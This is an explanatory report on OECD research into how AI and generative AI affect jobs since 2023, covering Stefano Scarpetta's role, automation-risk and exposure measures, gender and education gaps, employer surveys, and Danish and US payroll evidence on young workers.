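# Stefano Scarpetta and the OECD on generative AI and jobs since 2023

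## Scarpetta, the OECD and the conclusions of 2023

Stefano Scarpetta, an Italian labour economist, became chief economist of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on 1 April 2026. The OECD, based in Paris, compares the economies of its 38 mostly wealthy member countries and advises governments on policy. Scarpetta had directed its work on employment for the previous thirteen years, including when it published a long assessment of how artificial intelligence (AI) was affecting jobs in July 2023. The OECD concluded that AI had not yet reduced employment, but most of the evidence predated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request.

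Scarpetta took degrees in Rome and at the London School of Economics, and a doctorate at the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales. He joined the OECD in 1991 and has worked there since, except from 2002 to 2006, when he was labour market adviser and lead economist at the World Bank, according to the announcement of his appointment (OECD, 2026). He has published in journals including the *American Economic Review* and *Labour Economics*, and once edited the OECD's yearly *Employment Outlook*, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Stefano Scarpetta*. From 2013 he headed the Directorate for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs. The Festival dell'Economia's speaker page *Stefano Scarpetta* also lists migration, health, skills, gender and inequality in the directorate's remit. He now runs the Economics Department and speaks for the Secretary-General on economic questions, according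 to the OECD's *Chief Economist* page.

Not everything the OECD publishes on AI and work is Scarpetta's own work, and not all of it is an OECD position. The staff of the employment directorate write the *Employment Outlook* together. Andrew Green wrote the 2023 chapter on AI and jobs, while Scarpetta, as director, gave "extensive comments", according to the OECD's acknowledgements. The OECD (2026) states in the latest edition that the *Outlook* is published under the responsibility of the Secretary-General and does not necessarily reflect the official views of member countries. By then Mark Pearson, formerly Scarpetta's deputy, was acting director, and Scarpetta commented as chief economist. Working papers are further from an official position because they express the views of their named authors.

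*Beyond automation* (2024), a much-cited OECD chapter on generative AI and regional labour markets, came from the organisation's Centre for Entrepreneurship, SMEs, Regions and Cities, under Lamia Kamal-Chaoui, rather than from Scarpetta's employment directorate. The front matter of the report containing the chapter credits the centre and names Agustin Basauri as the chapter's lead author. The centre thanked several people for comments, including Glenda Quintini, who now heads a division of the employment directorate.

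### The Employment Outlook of July 2023

In *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, Green (2023) began with the tasks that make up a job. His example is a warehouse where workers walk to the shelves to pick out goods. If the firm buys an AI system that brings the shelves to the workers, it needs fewer pickers. This is displacement, in which workers lose jobs, or never get them, because AI does the work. But the system also lowers the firm's costs. If the firm cuts its prices and wins more orders, it may hire more packers and forklift operators, which economists call the productivity effect. The moving shelves also create new work for people who monitor and maintain them (the reinstatement effect). Economists can't tell from theory alone which of these effects is largest, so Green turned to the data.

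Scarpetta found almost no effect of AI on employment across whole economies. Felten, Raj and Seamans had compared occupations within US states and found no effect on employment growth between 2010 and 2016. Acemoglu and colleagues had found no statistically significant effect in US local labour markets up to 2017 or in detailed US occupations up to 2018. In a US Census Bureau survey of more than 300,000 businesses, 26% of the firms adopting AI said it had led them to employ more people, and fewer than 10% said it had led them to employ fewer. Over the previous ten years, employment had grown for highly skilled workers, whose jobs overlap most with what AI can do, relative to less skilled workers.

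Two studies that looked more closely were less comforting. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that firms with more work suited to AI had cut advertisements for jobs that did not require AI skills. Grennan and Michaely found that equity analysts, who predict how shares will perform, were more likely to leave the profession the more they covered companies with plenty of public data, which an AI system could analyse just as easily. These were the only studies Green knew of that tried to separate displacement from the productivity effect, and in both, displacement was stronger.

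Both sets of findings can be true mostly because so few firms were using AI. Only 3.2% of US businesses used it between 2016 and 2018, and effects confined to so few firms are hard to see in national figures. Firms also tend to reduce staff gradually. A Canadian maker of car parts told OECD researchers that it introduced AI software to cut metal moulds and then shrank its workforce through planned retirements, with no immediate layoffs. So the absence of job losses in 2023 was weak evidence that AI would spare jobs once most firms used it. Green left open the possibility of later losses by subtitling his chapter *No signs of slowing labour demand (yet)*.

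### What workers feared

In 2022 the OECD also surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to its *The impact of AI on the workplace*. Three in five workers feared they could lose their job to AI within ten years, Reuters reported in a story carried by TechCentral, a South African news site, on 11 July 2023. The World Employment Confederation's *OECD urges to prepare for AI revolution* gives the share as 63% in finance and 57% in manufacturing. Only about 20% of workers had high levels of concern, according to People Matters' *AI revolution poses threat to 27% of jobs, OECD study reveals*.

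In their working paper on the same surveys, *The impact of AI on the workplace*, Lane, Williams and Broecke found that workers and employers were "generally very positive" about AI's effect on performance and working conditions. Most firms that had adopted AI said it had not changed their employment. Slightly more reported a fall than a rise, but the difference was not statistically significant.

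The three-in-five figure therefore measures what workers expected of the next decade before they had seen ChatGPT. It also doesn't represent workers in general, because the OECD surveyed only two industries in seven countries.

### How the OECD arrived at 27%

The most widely reported figure from the 2023 *Outlook* was that 27% of employment was in the occupations at highest risk of automation. TechCentral ran the Reuters story under the headline "OECD warns of AI-induced jobs bloodbath", although the story reported early on that there was little evidence of any significant impact on jobs so far. The figure does not support that headline because of how the OECD calculated it.

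The data came from Lassébie and Quintini (2022), *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*. They asked experts, mostly in AI, to rate how far technology could perform each of 98 skills and abilities. The experts were asked to consider only technology that existed at the end of 2021, including robots and ordinary software as well as AI. An occupation's risk score is the average of the experts' ratings for the skills it uses, weighted by each skill's importance in that occupation. The importance weights come from O*NET, a US government database.

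To calculate the 27%, Green ranked the occupations by score, chose the top quarter as high risk, and counted how many people worked in them in 2019. The share of employment at high risk was lowest in Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Sweden, and highest in Hungary, the Slovak Republic and the Czech Republic.

With this method, there is always a top quarter of occupations, however good or bad the technology. If every occupation employed the same number of people, the answer would be 25% in any year, even one in which machines could do hardly anything. The 27% is therefore a very poor measure of overall danger, but it helps in comparing countries, because it shows where the more automatable occupations employ more people.

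Reuters described the cut-off differently, as using more than 25 of 100 easily automated skills, and many later accounts repeat this. The OECD uses a similar rule elsewhere. In *Beyond automation*, its regional centre took the same expert ratings, called a skill "highly automatable" if its average rating was above 3.5, and counted an occupation as high risk if more than 25% of its skills passed that mark. This put 12% of employment at high risk, less than half of Green's figure, with regional shares ranging from under 1% in Greater London to almost 29% in La Guajira, Colombia. The two calculations cover somewhat different countries and years, but the choice of cut-off clearly matters a great deal. Lassébie and Quintini found that only 18 to 27% of the skills in the highest-risk occupations were highly automatable, so some of the jobs in the top quarter would not count as high risk under the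 25% rule.

An earlier OECD working paper, *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* (2016), put the share of automatable jobs at 9% across 21 countries. It looked at the tasks of individual workers, whereas previous studies had classed whole occupations as automatable or not. By 2018 the OECD estimated that 14% of jobs were at high risk, according to MIT's *OECD estimates 14% of jobs at high risk of automation*. Scarpetta said at the time that the estimates were "subject to considerable uncertainty", as quoted in Robotics and Automation News' *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs* (2018). Because the definitions changed, the sequence 9, 14, 27, 12 should not be taken as evidence of a danger that rose and then fell.

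Even with a better cut-off, a risk score would not forecast job losses. It has no time frame, and it leaves out any new jobs that appear. It also leaves out cost, and a firm will replace a worker only if the machine is cheaper as well as capable. Because roughly three quarters or more of the skills in the riskiest occupations are not highly automatable, Lassébie and Quintini expected those jobs to change rather than disappear completely, with workers retraining as machines took over some of their tasks.

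The evidence so far fits this reading. Georgieff and Milanez, whose 2021 study Green cites, found that employment in high-risk occupations had grown more slowly than in other occupations but had not shrunk. The OECD's regional centre found that between 2011 and 2019, regions with more high-risk employment had not, on average, lost significant numbers of jobs or created jobs more slowly than other regions. The employment directorate has continued to use the 27% figure. Pearson (2025) showed it on a slide at a workshop in September 2025, still with 2019 employment data, under a heading that there was no sign of net job losses from AI "(yet)".

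### Exposure is not risk

The 2023 *Outlook* also measures exposure, which is the degree of overlap between the work of an occupation and what AI can do. This second measure identifies a nearly opposite group of workers. Green is explicit that exposure has no direction, so a highly exposed worker might lose the job to AI or use AI to do the same job faster and better.

The *Outlook* ranks managers among the occupations most exposed to AI, because so much of their work consists of ordering information and other mental tasks at which AI had improved. They are also among the occupations at lowest risk of automation, because their jobs require many other skills that no technology could supply in 2021. Farming, fishing and forestry workers have low exposure, since AI alone overlaps little with work that depends on physical strength, but they rank near the top for automation risk, which also takes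 robots and other machinery into account.

High exposure to AI does not necessarily lead to displacement. Chief executives, for example, are also among the most exposed, but Green thought firms would probably always need a human in charge, for legal and ethical reasons, however many of the job's tasks AI learned to do.

Exposure, risk of automation and displacement cannot be used interchangeably. Exposure and risk of automation are judgements about what technology can do, based on descriptions of occupations. Displacement happens to people, and finding it requires looking at who is employed and who gets hired.

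### The question left open

Green's evidence was old for such a fast-moving technology. His exposure scores reflected progress in AI between 2010 and 2015, and the main employment studies ended by 2018. He defended the lag by arguing that firms need years to adopt an invention before it can affect jobs, which is a reasonable defence for a study of the past. But he also warned that his findings did not account for generative AI, which might overturn some of them.

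He had some reason to think that the ranking of occupations would hold. The first researchers to recalculate exposure with ChatGPT in mind still found that well-paid, highly educated workers were the most exposed. The employment findings were much less secure. Managers and professionals had done well in the 2010s partly because AI could do some of their work but not the rest. A system that drafts documents, writes code and answers questions on almost any subject might take over some of the remaining work, or it might make the same people more productive and more sought after. The data of 2023 could not show whether employment would keep growing among the workers most exposed to AI once generative AI was widely used.

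## Which workers are most exposed to generative AI

Two OECD studies found that university graduates are far more exposed to generative AI than workers with little education, but their findings on women differ. *Beyond automation*, the regional chapter published in November 2024, scores a job by how many of its tasks a worker could finish in half the time with generative AI. An October 2024 paper from Scarpetta's employment directorate scores a job by comparing the abilities it requires with what AI has become good at.

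### The time-saving measure

The time-saving measure uses ratings from Eloundou and colleagues' *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a study whose corresponding author worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They split each occupation into tasks and judged whether someone using a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could finish each task in half the time or less with no loss of quality. One task that could go faster is emailing an online shop's customers to confirm that their orders have shipped.

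The OECD's regional centre then classed an occupation as exposed if at least 20% of its tasks passed the test, and as highly exposed if at least 50% did. Everyone in an occupation gets the same label, so the centre could estimate the share of exposed workers in a region from the number of people in each occupation.

Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks, each taking two hours of a 40-hour week. If AI halves the time for four of them, the job counts as exposed because those four are 20% of its tasks. The worker saves four hours, or 10% of the week. If AI halves the time for ten tasks, the job is highly exposed and the worker saves 25% of the week. AI may therefore barely change an "exposed" worker's job. In real jobs, some tasks take much longer than others, so the time saved could be more or less than in this example.

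By this measure, about 26% of workers in OECD countries are exposed and only 1% are highly exposed. Home health aides have no exposed tasks, while more than 20% of financial examiners' tasks and more than 50% of programmers' and translators' tasks are exposed. These figures assume that people use ChatGPT 3.5 or something similar by itself.

The centre also estimated how many workers would be exposed if firms built the same models into other software, such as code editors. About 70% of workers would then be exposed, and 39%, including insurance underwriters, would be highly exposed. This scenario doesn't require better AI, but the estimate depends on the raters' judgement of which software would be easy to develop.

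The size of the exposed group depends heavily on the method. *Beyond automation* cites a study that used GPT-4 to rate tasks and classed only 15.3% of the world's jobs as exposed. It also cites a Canadian study that used the ability-based measure and put the share in Canada at 57%. "A quarter of workers" is therefore best read as the result of one particular threshold. The measure is more useful for comparing groups of workers than for estimating how many are exposed.

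### Cities, offices and graduates

On average, 32% of workers in urban areas are exposed to generative AI, against 21% elsewhere. The chapter gives a range of 13% to 48% across regions. The OECD's press release gives a high of 45%, "in urban regions such as Stockholm (Sweden) and Prague (Czechia)", and a low of 13%, in rural regions such as Cauca in Colombia. The true maximum is probably 48%, since the release's wording suggests that the press office chose well-known examples rather than the most exposed region.

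Most regional differences in exposure come from each region's mix of industries. In the European Union, 71% of workers in information and communications are exposed, compared with 5% in agriculture. Cities have more of the office work that language models can speed up.

Education matters even more, with highly educated workers more than twice as exposed to generative AI as the least educated. On the older risk-of-automation scores, by contrast, less educated workers are 60 to 70% more at risk than highly educated ones. Women are slightly more exposed to generative AI than men, whereas men were at higher risk from earlier automation.

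The pattern reverses because generative AI does different tasks from earlier automation. Robots and older software mostly took over narrow, repetitive tasks, many of them in factories. In the European countries the centre studied, manufacturing, trade and construction accounted for almost 90% of the jobs at high risk of automation. Language models can draft reports, search documents and write code, but they cannot do manual work such as laying bricks or cleaning hotel rooms.

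The chapter probably overstates how much of this reversal is due to generative AI. It compares two different measures, one of whether technology could perform a skill and the other of whether a person could work faster. The exposure scores that Felten, Raj and Seamans published in 2021 already put managers and professionals near the top, so much of the contrast is between AI and other machines and predates ChatGPT.

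### The ability-based measure

Marguerita Lane (2024), in *Who will be the workers most affected by AI?*, used the 2021 measure by Felten, Raj and Seamans. It starts with ten applications of AI, including translation, image recognition and strategy games, and 52 human abilities, such as inductive reasoning and keeping a steady hand. People recruited online rated how closely each application relates to each ability. Adding up an ability's ten ratings gives its AI score, *A*. An occupation's exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by how prevalent (*L*) and how important (*I*) each ability is in that occupation:

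exposure = Σ(*A* × *L* × *I*) ÷ Σ(*L* × *I*)

An accountant, who relies mostly on reasoning and reading, therefore scores higher than a labourer, who relies on strength. Lane used an OECD survey of adult skills to adjust the scores for 22 countries and matched them to 2022 data on who works in each occupation. The table shows the five most and five least exposed occupations in Lane's figures.

| Occupation | Exposure (0 to 1) | With a tertiary education | Women |
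|---|---|---|---|
| IT professionals | 0.88 | 79% | 19% |
| Business professionals | 0.87 | 82% | 55% |
| Managers | 0.86 | 76% | 41% |
| Chief executives | 0.85 | 72% | 32% |
| Science and engineering professionals | 0.84 | 87% | 31% |
| Refuse and other elementary workers | 0.43 | 10% | 28% |
| Labourers | 0.42 | 8% | 28% |
| Food preparation assistants | 0.39 | 7% | 69% |
| Farm, forestry and fishery labourers | 0.34 | 8% | 35% |
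| Cleaners and helpers | 0.25 | 9% | 82% |

Lane then divided the occupations in all the countries into fifths by exposure. Workers with a university degree or equivalent make up 70% of the workforce in the most exposed fifth and 9% in the least exposed. Workers born abroad make up about 10% of the most exposed fifth and 19% of the least exposed, partly because they are concentrated in occupations where fewer people have degrees.

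The scores reflect AI progress between 2010 and 2015, but Lane argued that updating them for language models makes little practical difference, because the updated scores correlate almost perfectly with the originals (0.979).

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) produced the updated scores in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* by giving language modelling a weight of one and the other nine applications a weight of zero. They kept the same ratings and occupational descriptions, and added no information about what ChatGPT could do. The correlation between the original and updated scores therefore shows that the ranking hardly depends on which of the ten applications one counts, but it cannot show whether the arrival of much more capable AI changed the ranking.

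Even this limited update changed the top of the list considerably. Only four occupations appear in both the old and the new top 20: judges, history lecturers, psychologists, and arbitrators and mediators. Telemarketers rank first in the new list and do not appear in the old one. These changes probably don't affect Lane's finding on education much, because she sorts occupations into broad fifths, but claims about particular occupations are less secure.

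*The OECD AI exposure measure*, a newer OECD working paper from May 2026, compares what current AI can do in nine areas, including social and physical ones, with everything an occupation requires. A smaller gap means higher exposure. By this measure, routine information processing and administrative work are most exposed, and work involving complex decisions and responsibility is least exposed. Chief executives and lawyers are among the least exposed, according to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*.

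Lane's measure puts chief executives in the top five. The two results can both be right, because AI may overlap with much of an executive's work and still be far from doing all of it. But executives' rank depends on how exposure is defined. Clerical work ranks high on both measures, so the evidence that clerks are exposed is stronger.

### Are women more exposed than men?

The regional centre found that the share of tasks generative AI could speed up is 4 percentage points higher for women than for men, and would be just over 6 points higher once other software includes it. Lane found that women and men are roughly equally exposed. Women hold 40% of the jobs in her most exposed fifth of occupations and 51% in the next fifth, which includes many kinds of clerk. A year later, Euronews (2025) still reported this rough equality as the OECD's finding.

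The two findings differ less than they appear to. Women average 43% of the workforce across all the occupations in Lane's data. They make up 40% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 51% in the next fifth. The average of those two shares is 45.5%, so even Lane's figures lean slightly towards women being more exposed.

The rest of the difference probably comes from how the two studies weight and score occupations, although this is an inference from their methods. Lane's averages give every occupation in every country the same weight, however many people work in it, while the regional centre weighted occupations by employment. If a country had 100,000 clerks, 80% of them women, and 10,000 chief executives, 30% of them women, the unweighted average for the two occupations would be 55% women, but women would make up about 75% of the workers. If women are concentrated in large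 exposed occupations such as clerical work and teaching, Lane's method will understate their exposure.

Later OECD work supports this explanation. Milanez (2026), in *Who Will Be Most Affected by AI?*, used the same ability-based measure and found that women were more exposed on average than men in every country shown, by 0.01 to 0.13 on a scale of 0 to 1. So the measure does not itself make women and men look equally exposed. The gap between workers with a tertiary education and those with little education was much larger, at 0.21 to 0.53.

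Differences in how particular jobs are scored may also contribute. Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations that rely heavily on science and critical thinking tend to be less exposed on the time-saving measure, but Lane's measure puts science and engineering professionals, 69% of whom are men, near the top. Lane's data also include the United States, the OECD's largest economy, which the regional centre leaves out of its comparison of women and men because its US data do not record workers' sex.

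The regional centre attributes women's higher exposure mainly to education, health and social work, which employ over 30% of working women and about 9% of working men. Its own figures suggest that a larger cause is the number of men in construction and manufacturing, where exposure is 18 and 9 points below average, respectively. These two sectors employ nearly 32% of men but only 12% of women. Exposure is only 4 points above average in education and close to average in health and social work. By a rough calculation, construction and manufacturing add at least 1.8 points to the gap between the sexes, while education adds at most half a point. In a few regions, including Greater London and Zurich, men are more exposed than women.

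According to eTrade for all, researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, found that women are more exposed to generative AI than men in 88% of the countries they analysed, mainly because so many women do clerical and administrative work. The ILO put 16% of female-dominated occupations in its highest exposure categories, compared with 3% of male-dominated ones. Overall, women are probably somewhat more exposed than men, even though men hold most of the jobs at the very top of Lane's ranking.

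### Who actually uses AI

A worker can be highly exposed to AI without ever using it. Lane saw the main risk for women and workers without a tertiary education as missing out on AI tools that would make them more productive and on jobs working with AI. In the OECD's 2022 survey of finance and manufacturing, 41% of the men used AI at work in some way, compared with 29% of the women. AI users were also more likely than other workers to have a degree. The people who build and maintain AI systems, about 0.3% of the workforce in OECD countries, are mostly male graduates.

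Women use AI less than men even when they do the same job. The OECD's *Algorithm and Eve*, a policy brief based on Lane's paper, cites a Danish study in which women were 20 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT. The gap was still 17 points when the researchers, Humlum and Vestergaard, compared people in the same workplace and accounted for their specific tasks. They thought the best explanation was that more women than men said they needed training before using ChatGPT.

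Roughly equal numbers of women and men now use ChatGPT for personal tasks, but a gender gap remains at work. In a recent US survey, 36% of men and 25% of women used generative AI daily in their jobs, according to Business and Finance.

Some of the people who would benefit most from generative AI may not be using it. Lane cites early experiments with writing, customer support and programming in which it helped the weakest or least experienced workers most. These experiments compared people doing the same kind of work, so they do not show that a cleaner would gain more than a lawyer. Training may not reach the people who aren't using the tools either, since adults with low skills are 23 percentage points less likely to take part in it than other adults.

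### Limits of both measures

Both measures are based on AI as it was in 2023 or earlier. Eloundou and colleagues had in mind the GPT-3.5 models, not GPT-4, and Lane's scores reflect progress up to 2015. The regional centre's figures for "now" therefore reflect AI from several years ago, and 26% is probably too low for the AI of late 2026.

Both measures use job descriptions from the US database O*NET, but people with the same job title may do different tasks in Poland or Mexico. The ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) adds that such scores rest on the assumption that jobs will keep their present tasks, although new technology often leads firms to reorganise the work. Like the risk-of-automation scores, exposure scores leave out cost.

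Exposure doesn't show whether AI will help workers or replace them, so the regional centre also looked at job features that may protect against replacement, such as responsibility for others and face-to-face contact. Occupations that need more education seemed better protected, partly because the index counts long training as a protection.

Exposure scores also do not measure differences within an occupation. Lane gives the example of a young scientist in an entry-level job and an experienced research scientist at the same plant. They may do very different work and use AI differently, but they receive the same score. The scores therefore could not show whether firms were using AI in place of junior staff while keeping senior staff. That requires hiring data by age as well as by occupation.

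## What has happened to jobs so far

The OECD has found no sign that generative AI has caused widespread job losses. But its latest surveys, along with payroll records from Denmark and the United States, suggest that some firms have reduced hiring and that people early in their careers are most at risk.

A firm that needs fewer workers can lay people off or leave jobs unfilled. Unfilled jobs are much harder to detect than layoffs, because a graduate who can't find work usually has no way of knowing whether AI is the reason.

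### Employment growth from 2012 to 2022

In *Who will be the workers most affected by AI?*, Lane also tested whether employment had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. She used labour force surveys from 22 countries to calculate how employment in each occupation changed between 2012 and 2022. Each of her nearly 800 observations is one occupation in one country, such as managers in Poland. She then estimated this equation:

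*Y* = *α* + *β* × *AI* + *γ* × *X* + *u*

*Y* is the change in employment and *AI* is the occupation's exposure score. *α* allows for faster growth in some countries than in others, and *u* is the part of the change that the equation doesn't explain. *X* stands for other influences on employment, including robots, software, foreign trade, how easily firms could move the work abroad, and trends in each broad group of occupations. *β* measures the link between AI exposure and employment growth among otherwise similar occupations. Lane left out IT professionals and technicians because firms may have hired them to build AI.

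Over the decade, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than a similar one grew by 11.3 percentage points more. That figure is Lane's estimate of *β* (about 64) multiplied by one standard deviation of exposure (0.176 on a scale from 0 to 1).

The link between AI exposure and employment was stronger for women. By Lane's estimates, one standard deviation more exposure went with about 16% more employment for women by 2022, but only 7% more for men. Lane doubted that AI was the reason, because many exposed occupations had employed few women in 2012 and women were already moving into them. Among chief executives, for example, women's share rose from 25% to 32%. When Lane accounted for the share of women in each occupation in 2012, the figures became about 9% for women and 10% for men, so AI exposure probably did not favour women in particular.

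Lane found no negative link for any group of workers, including young workers and graduates, once she included the controls. For these two groups, though, the positive link became statistically significant only when she also accounted for how many of them worked in each occupation in 2012.

These results are almost no guide to generative AI's effect on jobs. ChatGPT appeared in the last weeks of the period, so nearly all the growth happened before firms could have used it. A positive link also doesn't prove that earlier AI created jobs. Lane found that the link grew steadily stronger as she moved the end of the period from 2019 to 2021, and suggested that this might be because AI was maturing and spreading. But the pandemic also hit during those years, when many office workers could work from home and many waiters and shop assistants could not. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, also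 changed its survey methods in 2021.

### Small and medium-sized firms in late 2024

In late 2024, more than 5,000 small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in Japan, Korea, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Germany and Austria answered an OECD survey. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* (2025) reports that 31% of them used generative AI. The share ranged from 23.5% in Japan to 38.7% in Germany, according to OECD slides by Salvi Del Pero (2026).

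Of the firms using generative AI, 83% said it had not affected how many people they employed, and 2% did not know. The other 15% reported a change, but Salvi Del Pero's slide is unclear about the direction. The order of the labels suggests that 9% reported a decrease and 6% an increase, but the heading, "So far, AI had a positive impact on jobs", fits only if the two figures are the other way round. If 31% of SMEs used generative AI and 15% of those saw a change, it had affected employment at only about one SME in twenty.

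Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

Surveys like these are better at finding out whether managers have noticed a change than at measuring what would have happened without AI. If a small accountancy firm uses AI to take on more clients without hiring the extra bookkeeper it would once have needed, its headcount stays the same and its owner could honestly report no effect. The SME survey also leaves out large companies, and SMEs account for only about 60% of business employment in OECD countries.

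### The 2026 surveys of employers and workers

On 1 December 2026 the OECD published results from two surveys, covering over 8,000 employers and over 22,000 workers. They repeat the 2022 surveys, which covered only finance and manufacturing, but are much larger and add questions, countries and industries.

The OECD brief *The employment impact of AI* concludes that the results "do not point to widespread AI-driven job displacement today". Few firms said AI had played a major role in cutting their headcount. But the risk of displacement seemed larger for early-career workers, low-skilled workers and people at large employers.

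The brief's summary refers to 14 countries, but the correct number is probably 13, since the OECD names that many on its survey page: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Luxembourg, Poland, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. In Belgium and Poland the OECD surveyed only workers, so the employer results come from 11 countries.

The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026) ("AI rarely leads to layoffs") gives figures it describes as preliminary. Of employers using AI, 39% had increased their headcount over the past year and 11% had reduced it, while 12% of other employers had reduced theirs. Most employers using AI (71%) expected it to have no effect on their headcount in the coming year.

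The OECD also asked the few firms that had cut jobs because of AI how they did it. Kommersant reports that 38% had only frozen hiring, 28% had only laid people off, and 31% had done both. Counting those that did both, 69% had frozen hiring and 59% had laid people off.

Among firms that had shrunk and blamed AI, 47% said the cuts had hit junior staff harder than experienced staff. These firms are a small share of employers that use AI. Out of 1,000 such employers, about 110 would have shrunk, and if half of those blamed AI, the 47% would be about 26 firms.

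According to Kommersant, 16% of workers seriously feared losing their own job to AI within a year, while 8% knew of AI-related job cuts where they worked. Young people and those who had not finished secondary school were more likely to be afraid. The 16% can't be compared with the three in five who were worried in 2022, because the earlier question covered the next ten years.

### Why growth among AI users proves little

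The 39% is not enough to conclude that AI creates jobs, because Kommersant does not report what share of firms without AI grew. The two figures for shrinking firms, 11% and 12%, are almost the same.

Even a large difference in growth would be hard to interpret, because firms that use AI differ from those that don't. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms were more likely to use it, and such firms tend to grow faster anyway. Growth may also lead to AI use, since a firm with plenty of orders may have the money for new software and a reason to want it.

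The share of firms that added or cut jobs also doesn't measure the change in total employment. If nine firms with 20 workers each hire one more person and a tenth firm cuts 500 of its 10,000 jobs, 90% of the firms have grown but total employment has fallen by 491.

### Payroll records from Denmark

In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), economists at Denmark's central bank, dealt with some of these problems by comparing each firm with its own past. They used an official survey to identify firms that first used AI in 2023, and followed those firms month by month through a register of every wage payment in the country. They estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022 and measured how far its employment later departed from that trend. They then compared the adopters with firms in the same industry that did not use AI.

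Before 2023, the two groups followed their trends almost identically. Afterwards the adopters fell behind, by about 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. Firms hired fewer people, and almost none of the gap came from layoffs. The number of workers who had joined within the past two years fell to roughly a quarter below trend. The decline was sharpest among young graduates. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment at adopters was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. Wages did not change.

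A firm can fall below its trend without shrinking. For example, a firm with 50 workers that was on course to have 56 by late 2025 would still have 50 if it ended up 11% below trend. If surveyed on whether its headcount had gone up or down, it would report no change. The Danish results are therefore compatible with the OECD's finding that few firms have cut jobs because of AI.

Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. A firm's managers may adopt AI and slow hiring as parts of one plan, such as a plan to save money. Two years is also a short period for estimating a trend, particularly when those years were a recovery from the pandemic's first wave. But the design is much stronger than a comparison of users and non-users in 2026. By 2025, 43% of the surveyed Danish firms used AI, up from 15% in 2023, and Bonin and colleagues argue that the firms that still don't use it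 are no longer a credible comparison group. The same objection applies to the OECD's figures of 11% and 12%.

The effect was too small to see in Denmark's total employment. Industries with more work exposed to AI lost jobs, but AI adoption accounted for only about a quarter of that pattern. The rest came from firms that were shrinking whether or not they had adopted AI.

### Young workers in the United States

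The best-known evidence on young workers comes from Stanford University. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample contains 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and ends in June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, using the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, which also underlie the OECD's time-saving measure.

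Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment in the whole sample grew by 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth by 4%.

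As in Denmark, the cause was weaker hiring rather than more young workers leaving or losing their jobs. The rate at which young workers left exposed occupations fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may affect young workers most because it can replace knowledge learned from books and courses more easily than knowledge gained from years of practice. New graduates have mostly the first kind. The researchers also used data from Anthropic on how people use its model, Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed whole tasks to Claude, but did not fall in the same way where users mostly worked on tasks with it.

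AI may not explain the whole gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so anything else that hurt young graduates would look like an effect of AI. When the researchers compared only the most and least exposed fifths, they found a gap of about 18 percentage points. It shrank to 9 points when they accounted for education, and to 8 when they also accounted for interest rates and remote work. The last estimate is not statistically different from zero. But AI may affect these workers through their education, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of the real effect. The researchers also found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree.

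A summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys and that exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT. But exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the changes after that were more than a return to normal. AI probably explains part of the 19%, but no one yet knows how much.

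The share of junior staff can also fall without a loss of junior jobs. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) studied the foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI, using job advertisements and employment records from 41 countries. The junior share of the workforce fell at these affiliates compared with similar ones, mainly because they employed more senior staff. Junior employment did not clearly fall.

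### Where the OECD and the payroll studies disagree

The payroll studies support the OECD's two main findings, that AI has not caused widespread job losses and that early-career workers face more risk. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports similar results for France. Permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment at firms that use AI intensively has not diverged from that at other firms.

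The OECD's brief puts the larger risk at large employers, but in Denmark the whole shortfall came from employers that had adopted generative AI and had the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time staff. These were about 15% below trend by late 2025, while larger adopters stayed on trend.

The two sources may disagree partly because they measure different things. A company with 10,000 workers is more likely than one with 20 to have cut at least one job because of AI, so it is more likely to report such a cut even if its total employment hardly changes. The large Danish adopters also moved employment from exposed occupations to others while keeping their total headcount on trend, so someone in an exposed job at a large company could be at risk even if the company wasn't shrinking. The OECD's surveys also didn't cover Denmark, so the disagreement may simply reflect differences between countries.

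The sources also differ on education. The OECD found more risk for low-skilled workers, but Bonin and colleagues found the sharpest decline among young people with degrees, as one would expect from the exposure scores. Lane suggests one way low-skilled workers could still fare worse. When AI takes over some of a highly educated worker's tasks, the employer may redesign the job because such workers are scarce and expensive to replace. Workers who are easier to replace have less protection, even if AI can do less of their work.

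## What Scarpetta says about generative AI and jobs

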